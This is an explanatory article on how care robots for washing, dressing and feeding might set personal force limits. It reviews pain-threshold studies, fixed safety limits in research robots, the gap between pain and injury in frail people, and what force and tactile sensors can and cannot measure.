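# How care robots learn each person's harm limits for touch

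## Why can a care robot not use one force limit for everyone?

Care robots help people with daily activities they can no longer manage alone, such as washing, dressing, eating or getting out of bed. They have to touch the people they help, and press on them for much of their work, whereas engineers usually design robots to keep clear of people.

When a robot arm washes the upper arm of a frail woman in her eighties, it must press a damp cloth lightly against her skin and drag it from the shoulder towards the elbow. Her skin is thin and bruises easily, so a push that the man in the next bed would hardly notice may hurt her or leave a mark that nobody sees until the next morning. The robot starts without knowing how much force is too much for her. She may not say so, because she has trouble speaking or because she has become used to putting up with things during a long illness.

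The force that hurts depends on the person, the place on the body and the day, and the force the robot needs depends on the task. Programming the robot never to exceed one force with anybody, say 10 newtons, would be the simplest remedy, but it would ignore these differences.

### Force, pressure and shear

Force is the strength of a push or pull, measured in newtons (N). A litre of water weighs about 10 N. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. If the robot pushes with 10 N through a flat pad the size of a hand, about 100 square centimetres, each square centimetre of skin carries 0.1 N. If the pad tilts so that only 2 square centimetres of its edge touch the arm, each carries 5 N, fifty times as much. A force sensor in the robot's wrist reads 10 N in both cases.

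Shear is force along the skin rather than into it, and it drags and stretches the skin. Every stroke of a washcloth produces some. How long a force lasts also matters. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025), a computer simulation of a robot putting food into a mouth, scores peak force and total force separately, because a brief high force can cause discomfort or injury and a low one can become uncomfortable if it goes on long enough. "Load" here means how hard a force is, over what area it acts, in which direction and for how long.

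*Towards an Assistive Robot that Autonomously Performs Bed Baths for Patient Hygiene* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that used a towel wrapped round a flat plate to wipe coloured powder off the arm and leg of its only test subject, the paper's first author. The robot aimed for a downward force of 1 to 3 N and would stop if the total force passed 30 N or an experimenter pressed a button. On the upper arm, it removed about 97% of the powder with an average downward force of 0.9 N. The horizontal forces averaged 2.0 and 2.9 N in the two directions, so the towel probably dragged on the skin harder than it pressed into it.

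The comfort limit is the force a person is willing to accept. Pain onset is the load at which pressure first feels slightly painful. Researchers measure it by pressing a probe of known area against the body with slowly rising force, and they call the result the pressure pain threshold. Injury is tissue damage, such as a graze or a bruise. The harm threshold is the load at which touch begins to hurt or injure a given person at a given place on the body. Most people feel discomfort before pain and pain before injury, so a complaint works as a warning. But someone with numb skin after a stroke may bruise without feeling pain.

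### What a person's reactions tell the robot

The washing robot's only direct evidence of this woman's harm threshold is how she reacts. This evidence is sparse, because she may wince at only one stroke in a wash of two hundred. Some of it is also delayed, because soreness or a bruise can appear hours or days later, with nothing to show which stroke caused it.

A person's reaction is also often ambiguous. A wince may mean that the cloth pressed too hard, that the water was cold, or that her shoulder ached when the arm moved. The man in the 2010 test said afterwards that he had felt threatened by the robot at first and had relaxed during the session, although the force was comfortable throughout. Software that monitored his face for signs of pain might well have raised an alarm in the first minute, and lowering the force would not have helped.

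Even a clear signal rarely gives the exact threshold. Suppose a person says nothing at 6 N and complains at 9 N. Their threshold, at that spot and on that day, lies between the two. Statisticians call this a censored observation, which means it shows only that a value lies above, below or between certain points. Usually the robot learns only one of these bounds. A stroke at 6 N without complaint sets no upper bound, and it suggests a threshold above 6 N only if the person would have complained otherwise.

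A robot can handle such evidence by assigning a probability to each possible threshold instead of settling on one. The probabilities before a piece of evidence are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior. In an invented example, the robot's program gives thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 N a one-in-three chance each before the first stroke. The robot then wipes at 7 N, and the person does not complain.

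- If the woman always speaks up when something hurts, her silence rules out 5 N, and the other two values rise to one half each.
- If she speaks up only half the time, silence is half as likely under a threshold of 5 N as under the others. The posterior is then one fifth for 5 N and two fifths for each of the other two.

In the second case there remains a 20% chance that the robot is already hurting her, after a stroke that looked like a success.

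### What robots do now

Robots have come closest to ordinary use in feeding. The robot in *FEAST* (2025) fed two care recipients three meals each in their homes and let them change its speed, gestures and other behavior by asking in plain language. *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm that runs off a wheelchair's battery and has fed people with multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injuries. In an earlier study, *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), robots placed food inside the mouths of 11 able-bodied adults.

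Dressing robots have worked on volunteers in laboratories. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), Hao, Wang and colleagues ran 264 trials in which a robot pulled a sleeve onto the arms of 12 people who kept moving. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports 252 trials with nine people.

Robot-assisted bathing is further behind. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, published in August 2026, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied adults while wearing pressure-sensing gloves, then used the recordings to drive a soft robot hand. The hand has washed only a mannequin, and the researchers write that the system is not ready for people. Washing someone in bed also requires moving their limbs out of the way, which *Manip4Care* (2025) treats as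 a separate planning problem.

*CART-MPC* (2025) finds a large gap between the lifting help care recipients need and what robots offer. The robot in *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) operates a commercial transfer aid so that the robot doesn't have to bear the patient's weight. The humanoid in *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) has carried a 15 kg mannequin from bed to wheelchair, but has not carried a person.

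The usual safeguard is a fixed force limit and an emergency stop. A caregiving system that a Cornell University group presented in June 2026 relies on both, although nearly everything else about it adapts. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's software, which maps the room, the people in it and the tool in the robot's gripper, then derives rules from the map. Some rules are hard, such as keeping a minimum distance from a human, and others are soft, such as not blocking the view of the television. A filter changes each movement command as little as it can while keeping the hard rules and, where possible, the soft ones.

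These rules can concern distance, region, orientation or velocity, but not force. When the robot brings food to the mouth, a controller makes the arm yield to contact, and the robot makes an emergency stop if the measured force exceeds a predefined limit. Five people aged 20 to 26 tried each scenario, all of which involved feeding or meal preparation. Bathing and grooming took place only in simulation. In simulated bed bathing, the robot satisfied all its rules at once about 66% of the time, the lowest figure of the eight situations compared.

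Fixed limits differ widely from one laboratory to the next. Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) built a utensil holder that snaps under excessive force (*Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*). Hawkins, King and colleagues describe a robot that a man with quadriplegia used to shave his own face (*Informing Assistive Robots with Models of Contact Forces*).

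| Task | Study | Force that triggers the safeguard | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food into the mouth | *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* | 3 N, robot stops | 11 people |
| Shaving | Hawkins and colleagues | 10 N, arm backs away | 1 person |
| Dressing | Hao and colleagues | 18 N, trial ends | 12 people |
| Washing a limb | King and colleagues | 30 N, robot stops | 1 person |
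| Feeding utensil | Chang and colleagues | 65 N, holder breaks | drop-test rig |
| Dressing | *Dressing in Motion* | 120 N, tool-force threshold | 9 people |

Some of the spread is reasonable, since some limits are for the mouth and others for the arm, and the force measured at the robot's tool is not the same as the force on the skin. The difference between the two dressing limits is harder to explain, because both robots pull a garment over a volunteer's moving arm, yet one limit is almost seven times the other.

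The reasons given for the studies' force limits, where there are any, are based on other machines or other people. Hao and colleagues took their 18 N limit from an earlier dressing study. King and colleagues defended 30 N by citing an oral rehabilitation robot with a limit of 39.2 N. The 10 N limit for shaving came from a pilot study of able-bodied people.

Setting a separate force limit for each body region solves only part of the problem. The standard ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people, has such limits, but He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* that these limits are fixed whatever the context. For their own simulated bathing tests, they multiplied the published pain-onset force for each region by 0.35, which gives 35 N for the upper arm and 21 N for the abdomen.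 The resulting limits are more cautious, but they still allow the same 35 N on a frail woman's upper arm as on that of a healthy man of thirty.

The emergency stop is meant to back up the force limit, but it works only if somebody can use it. Gordon and colleagues put a button beside the user's head, and for people who cannot move their heads, an experimenter sits next to the robot with a switch. The stop also comes only after discomfort has begun, and it does not prevent a bruise that nobody can yet see or feel. Unless someone changes the limit, the robot uses the same one for the next wash.

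### Too much force and too little

Tests of the shaving robot are a rare case in which both an injury and the force behind it were recorded. Henry Evans nicked and grazed his skin while using the robot in the first test, when the shaver pressed on his face with about 25 N. Hawkins and colleagues then made the arm back away whenever the force passed 10 N. Evans triggered this reaction a few times, learned to stay below the limit, and shaved his cheek and chin without harm. So a fixed limit can work well, at least for one man with one tool on one part of the body. But a limit that suits wiping a limb with a towel can be dangerous when shaving a cheek. The 25 N that broke Evans's skin would not have stopped the bed-bath robot, and it is well under the 35 N that the simulated bathing tests allow on an upper arm.

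Setting a very low limit for everybody can harm the people it is meant to protect. A cloth that barely touches the skin leaves sweat and dirt behind, and a loose hold on someone who is standing up may let them fall. King and colleagues cite an older trial in which six people with disabilities tried a robot that could both shave and wipe their faces. The participants liked a soft, yielding arm for shaving but disliked it for wiping because it gave way too much. The humanoid robot in *GentleHumanoid* (2025) learns to cap the force it applies, with low caps for hugs and higher ones for the firmer support needed to help a person out of a chair.

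In the bathing recordings, pressure also varied within a single wash. When clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the body, and the wiping hand pressed less. A force limit low enough to keep the wiping gentle might leave the robot unable to hold the person still.

He and colleagues roughly measured this trade-off in simulation. One control method completed 72.9% of its bathing tasks, but only 56.4% when success also required touching the correct body region and keeping the force within the limit. A second method touched more lightly and steadily, and completed 27.9%. The lighter touch may not be why it completed fewer tasks, since the two methods differ in many other ways. Neither the number of completed tasks nor a low force is enough to show that a wash went well.

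Hawkins and colleagues asked nine students to wipe powder off their own faces with a force-sensing tool. Each student tended to use a similar force from stroke to stroke, but the force varied far more between students than within any one student. Some students' ranges did not overlap at all. One pressed so much harder than the rest that the researchers left his wiping data out of the pooled figures; the others aimed for 8.2 N or less, including when shaving. The students were healthy and aged 20 to 25, and the forces they chose are weak evidence of what would have hurt them. The researchers took the result as a reason to let users tune the force of an assistive robot.

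A force limit that is right for someone today may also be wrong next month. The 21 care recipients consulted for *FEAST* said that what they wanted from a robot changed with their energy during the day and with their illness over time, and one suggested updating the robot as the disease progressed. Their comments were about using a feeding robot, not pressure on the skin, but there is little reason to expect the force that skin and joints can tolerate to be more stable.

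Some designs already allow for a personal limit. *PrioriTouch* (2025) stores a separate comfort limit for each part of the body. Chang and colleagues can change the force at which their utensil holder snaps by printing it with a deeper slot or thicker walls. This lets them match a user's comfort and pain tolerance, but someone has to find out what that tolerance is first.

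## How much do people differ in what hurts or injures them?

Much of what researchers know about how much force makes touch painful comes from work on factory robots. A robot that shares a workbench with people may knock into someone or trap a hand, so the engineers who set its limits need to know how much force causes pain. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) measured pain onset at 28 places on the body in 112 healthy adults of working age. They also published a formula for the spread of results at each place, which readers can use to calculate what share of people a given force would hurt.

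### Pressing until it hurts

In the slow tests, an experimenter turned a crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer's body at 1 mm per second. The volunteer pressed a handheld switch as soon as the pressure became slightly painful, which made the rod spring back. The rod's tip was either a soft foam disc 3 cm across ("blunt") or a 1.4 cm square of aluminium with rounded edges ("semi-sharp"). The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles in anticipation. They had also practised telling pain from discomfort.

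In the sudden tests, a 6.5 or 16.5 kg pendulum swung into the body, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said the last blow had hurt. The pain limit lay somewhere between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the researchers used the midpoint. The force limits for these blunt impacts were on average 1.8 times as high as those for slow pushes. A robot that washes or lifts someone mostly applies force slowly, so the lower limits for slow pushes matter more for care.

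Doctors examined the candidates and turned away those with conditions that might cause complications or distort the results. They also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, which lies close to vital nerves. No volunteer suffered even a slight injury.

The slow blunt test on the upper-arm bone used 40 of the 41 volunteers, a group of 13 women and 28 men with an average age of 41. In 202 presses on this spot, pain began at forces from 12.3 N to 189.6 N, about a fifteenfold difference, with a median of 55.1 N. The raw readings appear in an earlier project report, Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*.

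The size of the probe also mattered. At every place tested, people could take less force from the small metal square than from the foam disc. Behrens and Pliske suggest that the force limit first rises with contact area, because pressure determines whether a small contact hurts. They suggest that it stops rising once the contact is large enough, because weak signals from many nerve endings add up in the spinal cord. Nobody tested a probe larger than the 3 cm disc, so we don't know how much more force a hand-sized washing pad could apply before it hurt.

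### From readings to percentages

Behrens and colleagues fitted the readings with a log-logistic distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape as the logarithm of the force increases. For a force of y newtons, the share of people who already feel pain is

F(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

Here x is 0 for a group of women, 1 for a group of men and a fraction for a mixed group. The intercept β₀ sets the women's median, β₁ measures how far the men's median is above it, and the shape α measures how much people of the same sex differ. For slow blunt contact on the upper-arm bone, β₀ is 3.72, β₁ is 0.36 and α is 0.25.

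The median is the force y at which F(y) equals one half, which happens when ln y equals β₀ + β₁x. For women, ln y is 3.72, so the median is about 41 N. For men, ln y is 4.08, so the median is about 59 N, 43% higher than for women.

A force of about 20 N hurts the most sensitive 5% of women, and 86 N hurts all but the least sensitive 5%. The first figure comes from multiplying the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.95, which is −2.94, by the shape to get −0.74. Adding this to 3.72 gives 2.98, the natural logarithm of about 20. The same calculation with 0.95/0.05 gives the second figure.

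Among healthy women of working age, the force at which pain begins at a single spot varies more than fourfold, even without the extremes. The typical difference between men and women is much smaller, and knowing a person's sex narrows the range only a little. The 20 N figure is less certain than the median because, with 13 women in the group, it depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on any one woman's reading.

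For a personal limit to be useful to a robot, each person's threshold must vary less between repeated tests than thresholds vary between people. This seems to be true of healthy volunteers. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, pressed a small probe three times on each of 15 places on 90 men aged 20 to 50. The wide spread in their results came mainly from differences between the men, and repeat readings agreed reasonably well at 13 of the 15 places. Behrens and colleagues cite another study that found the same for tests in separate sessions. These findings may not apply to someone whose illness or medication changes from week to week.

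### A limit that hurts three people in four

Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 70 N for slow blunt contact on the upper-arm bone. This is the 75th percentile of pain onset in a workforce that is 70% male. The formula gives the natural logarithm of the force as 3.72 + 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.25 × ln 3 ≈ 4.25, which corresponds to 70 N.

Three quarters of people's pain thresholds lie below a "75th percentile limit", so a robot that pressed with the full 70 N would hurt about three people in four (89% of women and 66% of men). The term can be misread as meaning that the limit protects three people in four.

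The average pain onset at this spot was 59 N, well below the proposed limit, and only a quarter of the 202 raw readings were above 70.8 N. Behrens and colleagues chose the 75th percentile because ISO/TS 15066 uses it for some of its pressure limits. But by their account, the same standard also forbids any unintended contact that goes beyond the onset of pain, so a robot pressing at the proposed limit would break that rule with most people it touched.

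The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 are higher still. They are provisional values estimated from earlier literature. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the upper-arm limit as 150 N. The log-logistic model predicts that this force on the upper-arm bone hurts 99% of women and 98% of men. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has since incorporated ISO/TS 15066, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Work on a separate document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a notice from the German standards body DIN.

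The same calculation works for other parts of the body a washing robot would touch. These figures are for women under slow blunt contact, worked out from the parameters Behrens and colleagues published.

| Place | Median pain onset | Force that hurts the most sensitive 5% | Proposed limit | Women in pain at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 24 N | 6 N | 40 N | 75% |
| Abdomen | 25 N | 9 N | 60 N | 93% |
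| Breastbone | 37 N | 15 N | 80 N | 93% |
| Upper-arm bone | 41 N | 20 N | 70 N | 89% |
| Shoulder muscle (deltoid) | 52 N | 20 N | 100 N | 88% |
| Forearm muscle | 63 N | 29 N | 100 N | 86% |
| Thigh muscle | 81 N | 34 N | 140 N | 87% |
| Shin | 104 N | 51 N | 150 N | 82% |

The shin can take about four times as much force as the abdomen. Even within the upper arm, muscle and bone have different median limits. Behrens and colleagues warn that their limits hold only for the exact spots they pressed, because sensitivity can change considerably within a small region. A robot that learns what a person accepts on one spot therefore has only rough evidence about nearby spots.

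He and colleagues set the limits in their simulated bathing tests at 35% of pain-onset forces, which must have been 100 N for the upper arm and 60 N for the abdomen. Behrens and colleagues propose the same values for the deltoid and the abdomen. The table shows that these forces already hurt most people, so the reduction protects fewer people than it appears to. In the model, a force at the reduced upper-arm limit of 35 N hurts 22% of women on the deltoid and 34% on the upper-arm bone, and 21 N on the abdomen hurts 38%.

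Ordinary wiping needs far less force than this. King and colleagues' bed-bath robot applied 1 to 3 N, which hardly any healthy adult would find painful on the arm. Pain becomes a realistic risk for a healthy person when the pad tilts onto its edge, the robot has to hold or move a limb, or its control fails.

### Are pain-onset limits too strict?

Behrens and colleagues worry instead that a robot that must never cause pain has to move so slowly that it may save a factory very little time. They cite small earlier studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that first caused pain. They therefore ask whether future standards should allow slightly more severe contact, up to the onset of injury.

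The German accident insurers already use two limits for how severe a collision may be. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* sets the limit either where pressure becomes painful or where swelling or a small bruise appears, depending on the risk in the particular workplace.

In a 2022 experiment, Han and colleagues pressed 40 healthy men in their twenties at 29 places, first until it hurt and then until the men could bear no more. On the upper-arm bone, three quarters of the men had begun to feel pain by 58 N, and three quarters had reached the most they could bear by 281 N. When the researchers photographed the men's skin at least a day later, a few had redness or minor bruises, and a specialist judged that none of them needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues concluded that robots could use the maximum bearable pain as their limit and gain productivity at little risk.

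The paper's evidence of harmlessness has a few gaps. It reports no skin or blood-vessel reaction of grade 3 or higher, but the captions of two example photographs give grade 3, which for blood vessels means a violet patch of bleeding under the skin. Most of the men were also still tender a day or two later at the base of the neck and on the breastbone, where little soft tissue covers the bone, though they noticed it only when someone pressed there.

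The wider evidence about injury is also thin. Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people. Park and colleagues state as an assumption that pain comes before mild injury. Their results fit this assumption. After 4,050 presses up to pain onset, a dermatologist found mostly dents and redness, with four scratches, and no mark lasted until the next day. But the participants were healthy men aged 50 or under, and the presses stopped when pain began.

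For such people, the case for looser limits is reasonable in a factory, where collisions should be rare and a short pain does no lasting damage, but it applies poorly to care. A washing robot touches the person on purpose, perhaps two hundred times in one session, and the person may be unable to pull away. The volunteers could end every press with a hand-held switch, and in the slow tests they had at least 45 seconds to recover before the next one. Even if every care recipient had a threefold margin between pain and bruising, a faster wash would not be a good reason to use it up.

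### Do older people hurt more easily?

Studies of older people give little support to the idea that a woman in her eighties feels pain at a lower force than a factory worker.

The study whose participants most resemble care recipients is *Pain thresholds in elderly individuals* (Gouvêa, Anuardo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 230 outpatients in São Paulo aged 60 to 96. The researchers pressed a probe onto the trapezius, the muscle between the neck and the shoulder, three times at five-minute intervals. Pain or discomfort began at an average of about 44 N per square centimetre in women and 63 in men. This difference was still large, although the researchers had expected it to disappear in old age because women's hormone levels fall after the menopause.

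Chronic pain also lowered the pain threshold. People who had been in pain for at least six months began to feel pain at about 45 N per square centimetre, and the others at 55. Part of that difference arose because chronic pain was more common among the women. After accounting for sex, chronic pain lowered the threshold by about 6 N per square centimetre, and being a woman lowered it by about 17. Age made no detectable difference between 60 and 96.

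Still, sex and chronic pain together explained only about 22% of the variation in that group. A robot could use both facts from a patient's file to start with a better prior, but that prior would not account for most of the differences between patients.

In other studies, thresholds stay level or rise with age, depending on the place on the body. Waller, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, tested 212 pain-free Australians aged 41 to 70. Again the women were more sensitive, and age had no effect among these participants. Those aged 50 to 70 were less sensitive at the neck than people in their early twenties from the same long-running project, and the women were also less sensitive at the lower back. The two age groups did not differ at the leg or wrist. In Park and colleagues' experiment, men over 30 tolerated more than younger men at every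 place tested.

Older people can be more sensitive than younger people to painful pressure on one part of the body and less sensitive on another. *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* (Martini, Ortis and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 young adults with 17 older ones at the heel, the sacrum (the bone at the base of the spine) and the breastbone. Pressure became painful for the older group at a load about 20% lower on the heel but about 18% higher on the sacrum, and the groups did not differ on the breastbone. Heat had to reach a higher temperature before it hurt the older group at both the heel and the sacrum.

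This is weak evidence about old age. The "older" group was healthy and had an average age of 55.5, and the difference at the sacrum barely reached statistical significance. The heel readings of the eight older women also look odd because they varied by about 15 kilopascals, compared with about 259 for the younger women. Still, the results are a reason not to lower a robot's force by one fixed percentage for everyone above a certain age.

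Comparing absolute numbers between laboratories is even riskier. Waller and colleagues compared their results with those of a pain-free Swiss group of similar age and found that the Swiss were clearly more sensitive at the lower back. The definition of pain also differs between studies. Volunteers in the study by Behrens and colleagues stopped at the first slight pain, while those in the study by Park and colleagues stopped when pain reached 4 to 5 out of 10. An engineer who took a starting value from one study and a percentage from another could get both badly wrong.

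### When injury comes before pain

Old age matters more for injury than for pain. The skin becomes thinner and less elastic, and its layers hold together less firmly. A dragging force that would only wrinkle younger skin can then peel the top layer away, an injury nurses call a skin tear. We can learn almost nothing about skin tears from the pain studies, because the experimenters pressed straight into the skin and took care to keep the probe from slipping. The instrument that Behrens and colleagues used for slow loads could not measure shear, so their limits leave out much of what a washcloth does to the skin.

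Martini and colleagues explain that long exposure to sweat, urine or other body fluids softens the skin and makes it less able to withstand pressure and shear. Their older participants rated wet surfaces as much less wet than the young ones did. An older person who has lain in damp bedding may therefore have weakened skin without noticing the damp, and people in this condition are often those who most need washing.

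Other conditions separate injury from pain in their own ways:

- Blood thinners make bleeding last longer. A press that breaks a tiny vessel may leave no mark on one person and a large bruise on another, although both felt the same.
- Nerve damage, for instance from diabetes or a stroke, can dull or remove the pain while the skin remains as easy to injure as before.
- Brittle bones can break when someone lifts or twists a limb. What matters is how strongly the bone bends, and the pressure on the skin may be slight.
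- After a stroke, weak muscles may no longer hold the shoulder joint together. Pulling on the hand or lifting the arm too far can then injure the shoulder, even with a gentle grip.

In the last two cases, the robot would need to limit how far it moves the arm and how hard it pulls or twists, instead of limiting contact force. A pressure pain threshold from the upper arm would not help it choose those values.

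A load that does not hurt can also injure someone if it lasts too long. Prolonged pressure, often together with shear, causes pressure ulcers, which are wounds over bony places such as the heel and sacrum. A healthy person feels uncomfortable and shifts position. Martini and colleagues describe how this reaction weakens or disappears when sensation fades, so the person does not move and the tissue gets too little blood. The pain tests lasted seconds, so they missed this danger, which matters for a robot that supports a leg on its arm while it washes underneath.

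None of these pain studies measured how far any such condition lowers the load that injures, and several excluded people who had one. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) excluded people with diabetes, stroke, high blood pressure, or diseases of the nerves, muscles or bones. Martini and colleagues excluded people with nerve damage or earlier pressure ulcers. Gouvêa and colleagues included outpatients with diabetes, who made up 23% of their sample, but excluded people with cognitive impairment. These exclusions protected volunteers and made the results cleaner, but they also left out many of the people a care robot would wash.

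Pain usually begins before bruising, but this order can easily change. If we take the factor of three at face value, a healthy person bruises at three times the load at which pain begins. For someone whose tissue bruises at a fraction s of the usual bruising load, and whose pain begins at p times the usual pain load, bruising begins at 3s/p times their own pain onset. In an invented case, a person's skin bruises at half the usual load and nerve damage raises their pain onset by half. The ratio is then 3 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 1, so pain and bruising begin at the same load. With slightly weaker skin or slightly duller nerves, bruising would begin first.

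A healthy worker nearly always feels pain before being injured, so a complaint marks the harm threshold fairly well. But suppose the woman in her eighties has the median pain onset of 41 N, takes a blood thinner and bruises at 25 N. A robot that slowly raised its force until she complained would settle below 41 N and could bruise her at every wash, and the bruises wouldn't show until hours later.

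## What can the robot feel, and what does it miss?

To stay below 25 N on one woman's arm, a robot has to measure how hard it presses. Every sensor in use measures the load on her skin indirectly. It measures something related, such as how hard a motor is working or how much a layer of foam is squeezed, and software estimates the load from that.

### From the motors to the cameras

The cheapest way to measure force is through the robot's own motors, using torque, or turning force. If something pushes with 10 N on a robot arm half a metre from a joint, it produces a torque of 5 newton-metres at that joint. Software can work backwards from the torques at all the joints to the force at the tool, after subtracting the torque the arm needs to hold itself up and move. Friction inside the joints is harder to subtract. In this example, missing 1 newton-metre of friction makes the force estimate wrong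 by 2 N, as much as the force of a gentle wipe. Hao and colleagues calculated their dressing robot's forces from joint torques and smoothed the readings over time, but warned that they might still be noisy.

A force sensor at the wrist avoids this friction because it sits between the arm and the tool. It measures force in three directions, and many models also measure torque. The reading includes the weight of everything beyond the wrist, so a sponge that soaks up 100 ml of water changes it by about 1 N. The sensor does not detect contact further up the arm, so the reading stays the same if the robot's elbow leans on the woman's hip while the sponge washes her shoulder.

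Tactile skin can fill this gap. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *CushSense*, describe a soft covering for a robot arm with 56 cells, each 3 cm square. A cell contains two sheets of conductive fabric with a squashy layer between them, which together form a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Its capacitance is

C = εA / d

where A is the area of the sheets, d is the gap between them and ε depends on the material in the gap. Pressing on the cell narrows the gap. If d shrinks by a fifth, C rises by a quarter, and a calibration table turns that rise into newtons. Other skins rely on electrical resistance. In the knitted one described in *Customizing Textile and Tactile Skins for Interactive Industrial Robots* (2023), pressure pushes conductive stripes together through a mesh, and the resistance falls as more of their surface touches.

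Capacitance can also reveal a body before the robot touches it. People conduct electricity, so an arm near an electrode changes the electrode's capacitance, even through a sleeve. *Tracking Human Pose During Robot-Assisted Dressing using Single-Axis Capacitive Proximity Sensing* (2017) used this effect to make a gripper follow an arm that moved up and down. In one set of tests, the gripper touched people only twice, each time for less than 0.4 seconds and with less than 2 N. *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019) added sideways tracking and also used the sensor for wiping limbs. Some newer skins have cells that measure both touch and nearness. The humanoid in *TACT* (2025) has 163 of these cells on its upper body.

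Cameras are the only sensors that can show where the person's whole body is and how they are lying. They do not measure force, although software can sometimes infer it from how far something soft has bent.

### The same force on a sponge and on its edge

If the robot presses on the woman's shoulder with 20 N through 20 square centimetres of sponge, the pressure is 1 N per square centimetre. If the holder tilts onto half a square centimetre of its hard edge, the force reading stays the same but the pressure rises to 40 N per square centimetre. That is close to the average pain threshold of the older women in the São Paulo study, which was 44 N per square centimetre at the muscle between neck and shoulder.

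A wrist sensor that also measures torque can detect when the tool presses off centre. Dividing the torque by the force gives the distance between the centre of the contact and the centre of the tool. A 20 N force on an edge 4 cm off centre produces a torque of 0.8 newton-metres, which a flat, well-centred sponge would not. But this calculation doesn't show the size of the contact, so a hard lump in the middle of the sponge would give the same reading as the whole sponge.

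Tactile skin is of limited help because each cell averages pressure over its own area. A cell in the skin that Xu and colleagues built covers 9 square centimetres. If the half-centimetre edge pressed on one cell with 20 N, the pressure calculated from that cell's reading would be about 2.2 N per square centimetre, one eighteenth of the true figure. Smaller cells would give a more accurate figure, but they need more wiring and are noisier. In their tests, cells 2 cm wide had about four times the noise of cells 8 cm wide.

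Lakshmipathy and colleagues doubt that very fine sensing helps much in bathing. Neighbouring sensors on their clinicians' gloves gave similar readings, and the shape of the hand affected where the pressure fell much more. They recommend having sensors on at least each region between two joints. This advice suits a soft hand, which spreads its load, better than a rigid sponge holder with corners.

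Their own robot hand shows that a controller can match the total pressure but distribute it differently from a clinician. The hand wore the same kind of glove, with 65 pressure sensors, and moved towards or away from a mannequin until the sum of the readings matched the clinician's. The sum followed the human recording fairly well, but the distribution over the hand did not. The researchers could not match the sensors one by one, because the rubbery hand and a human hand respond differently to the same pressure.

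The point of contact can also shift while the force stays steady. *TacHair* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a robot that strokes hair, where the strands slide under the tool, out of view of an outside camera. The robot's sensor is a small camera behind a soft membrane, which films the dents that the hair makes. Software divides the image into 20 bands, estimates the probability of contact in each, and calculates the centre of the contact. When the centre leaves a middle zone, the software slightly corrects the arm's movement. In trials on five artificial heads, this correction raised the share of strokes with well-maintained contact from 59.4% to 88.0%. Hu and colleagues point out that their measure describes the tactile image, not force or comfort. A washing robot could use the same method to detect a tilting pad, but nobody has yet shown this on a person's skin.

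Force sensors also don't detect which part of the body the robot is touching. In the simulated bathing tests by He and colleagues, a general-purpose robot control model called π0.5 made measurable contact in 30 of 140 runs, every time on the wrong part of the body. The median peak force was 15.4 N, below all the force limits in those tests, so at least half of these contacts would have passed a check on force alone.

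### Drag, repetition and hidden contact

Many touch sensors, including the skin by Xu and colleagues and the gloves in the bathing recordings, measure only the force pressing straight into their surface. In the 2010 bed-bath test, such a sensor would have missed the sideways forces on the upper arm, which were larger than the downward force. A three-direction force sensor at the wrist measures the total drag, but it cannot distinguish a cloth that slides easily over a wide area from one that sticks at a single spot and pulls the skin along.

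The raw readings also don't show how long a contact has lasted. A steady 2 N looks the same after one second and after ten minutes, so the software has to time the contact at every place where the robot supports the body. For repeated rubbing, it also has to record where each stroke lands, because two hundred light strokes spread over an arm are different from two hundred on the elbow. Lakshmipathy and colleagues already record each contact as a position on a digital model of the body's surface, so that their robot can repeat a clinician's strokes on a body of another shape. The same record could show how often and how hard a robot had rubbed each patch of skin, but someone would still have to find out how much rubbing a given person's skin can take.

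Cloth hides contact from cameras. When a robot pulls a sleeve over an arm, a small change in the angle of the elbow can make the fabric snag. Hao and colleagues note that the camera often cannot see this change, so their robot used force measurements as well as images. The person's body also hides contact. A camera above the bed cannot see where a robot's arm presses against the back of a thigh, and touch-sensitive skin on the robot's arm may be the only sensor that can locate the contact.

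Even visible contact can be hard to confirm from touch data. In the bathing recordings, a low but rising signal could mean that the hand had begun to touch the person, or that the sensor was drifting (its reading was changing without any change in force). A falling signal could mean a lighter touch or none at all. Some signals came from the clinician's thumb gripping the wipe against her palm. During gentle washing, many readings were barely distinguishable from noise, and some were below 0.04 N, the smallest force the sensors could detect.

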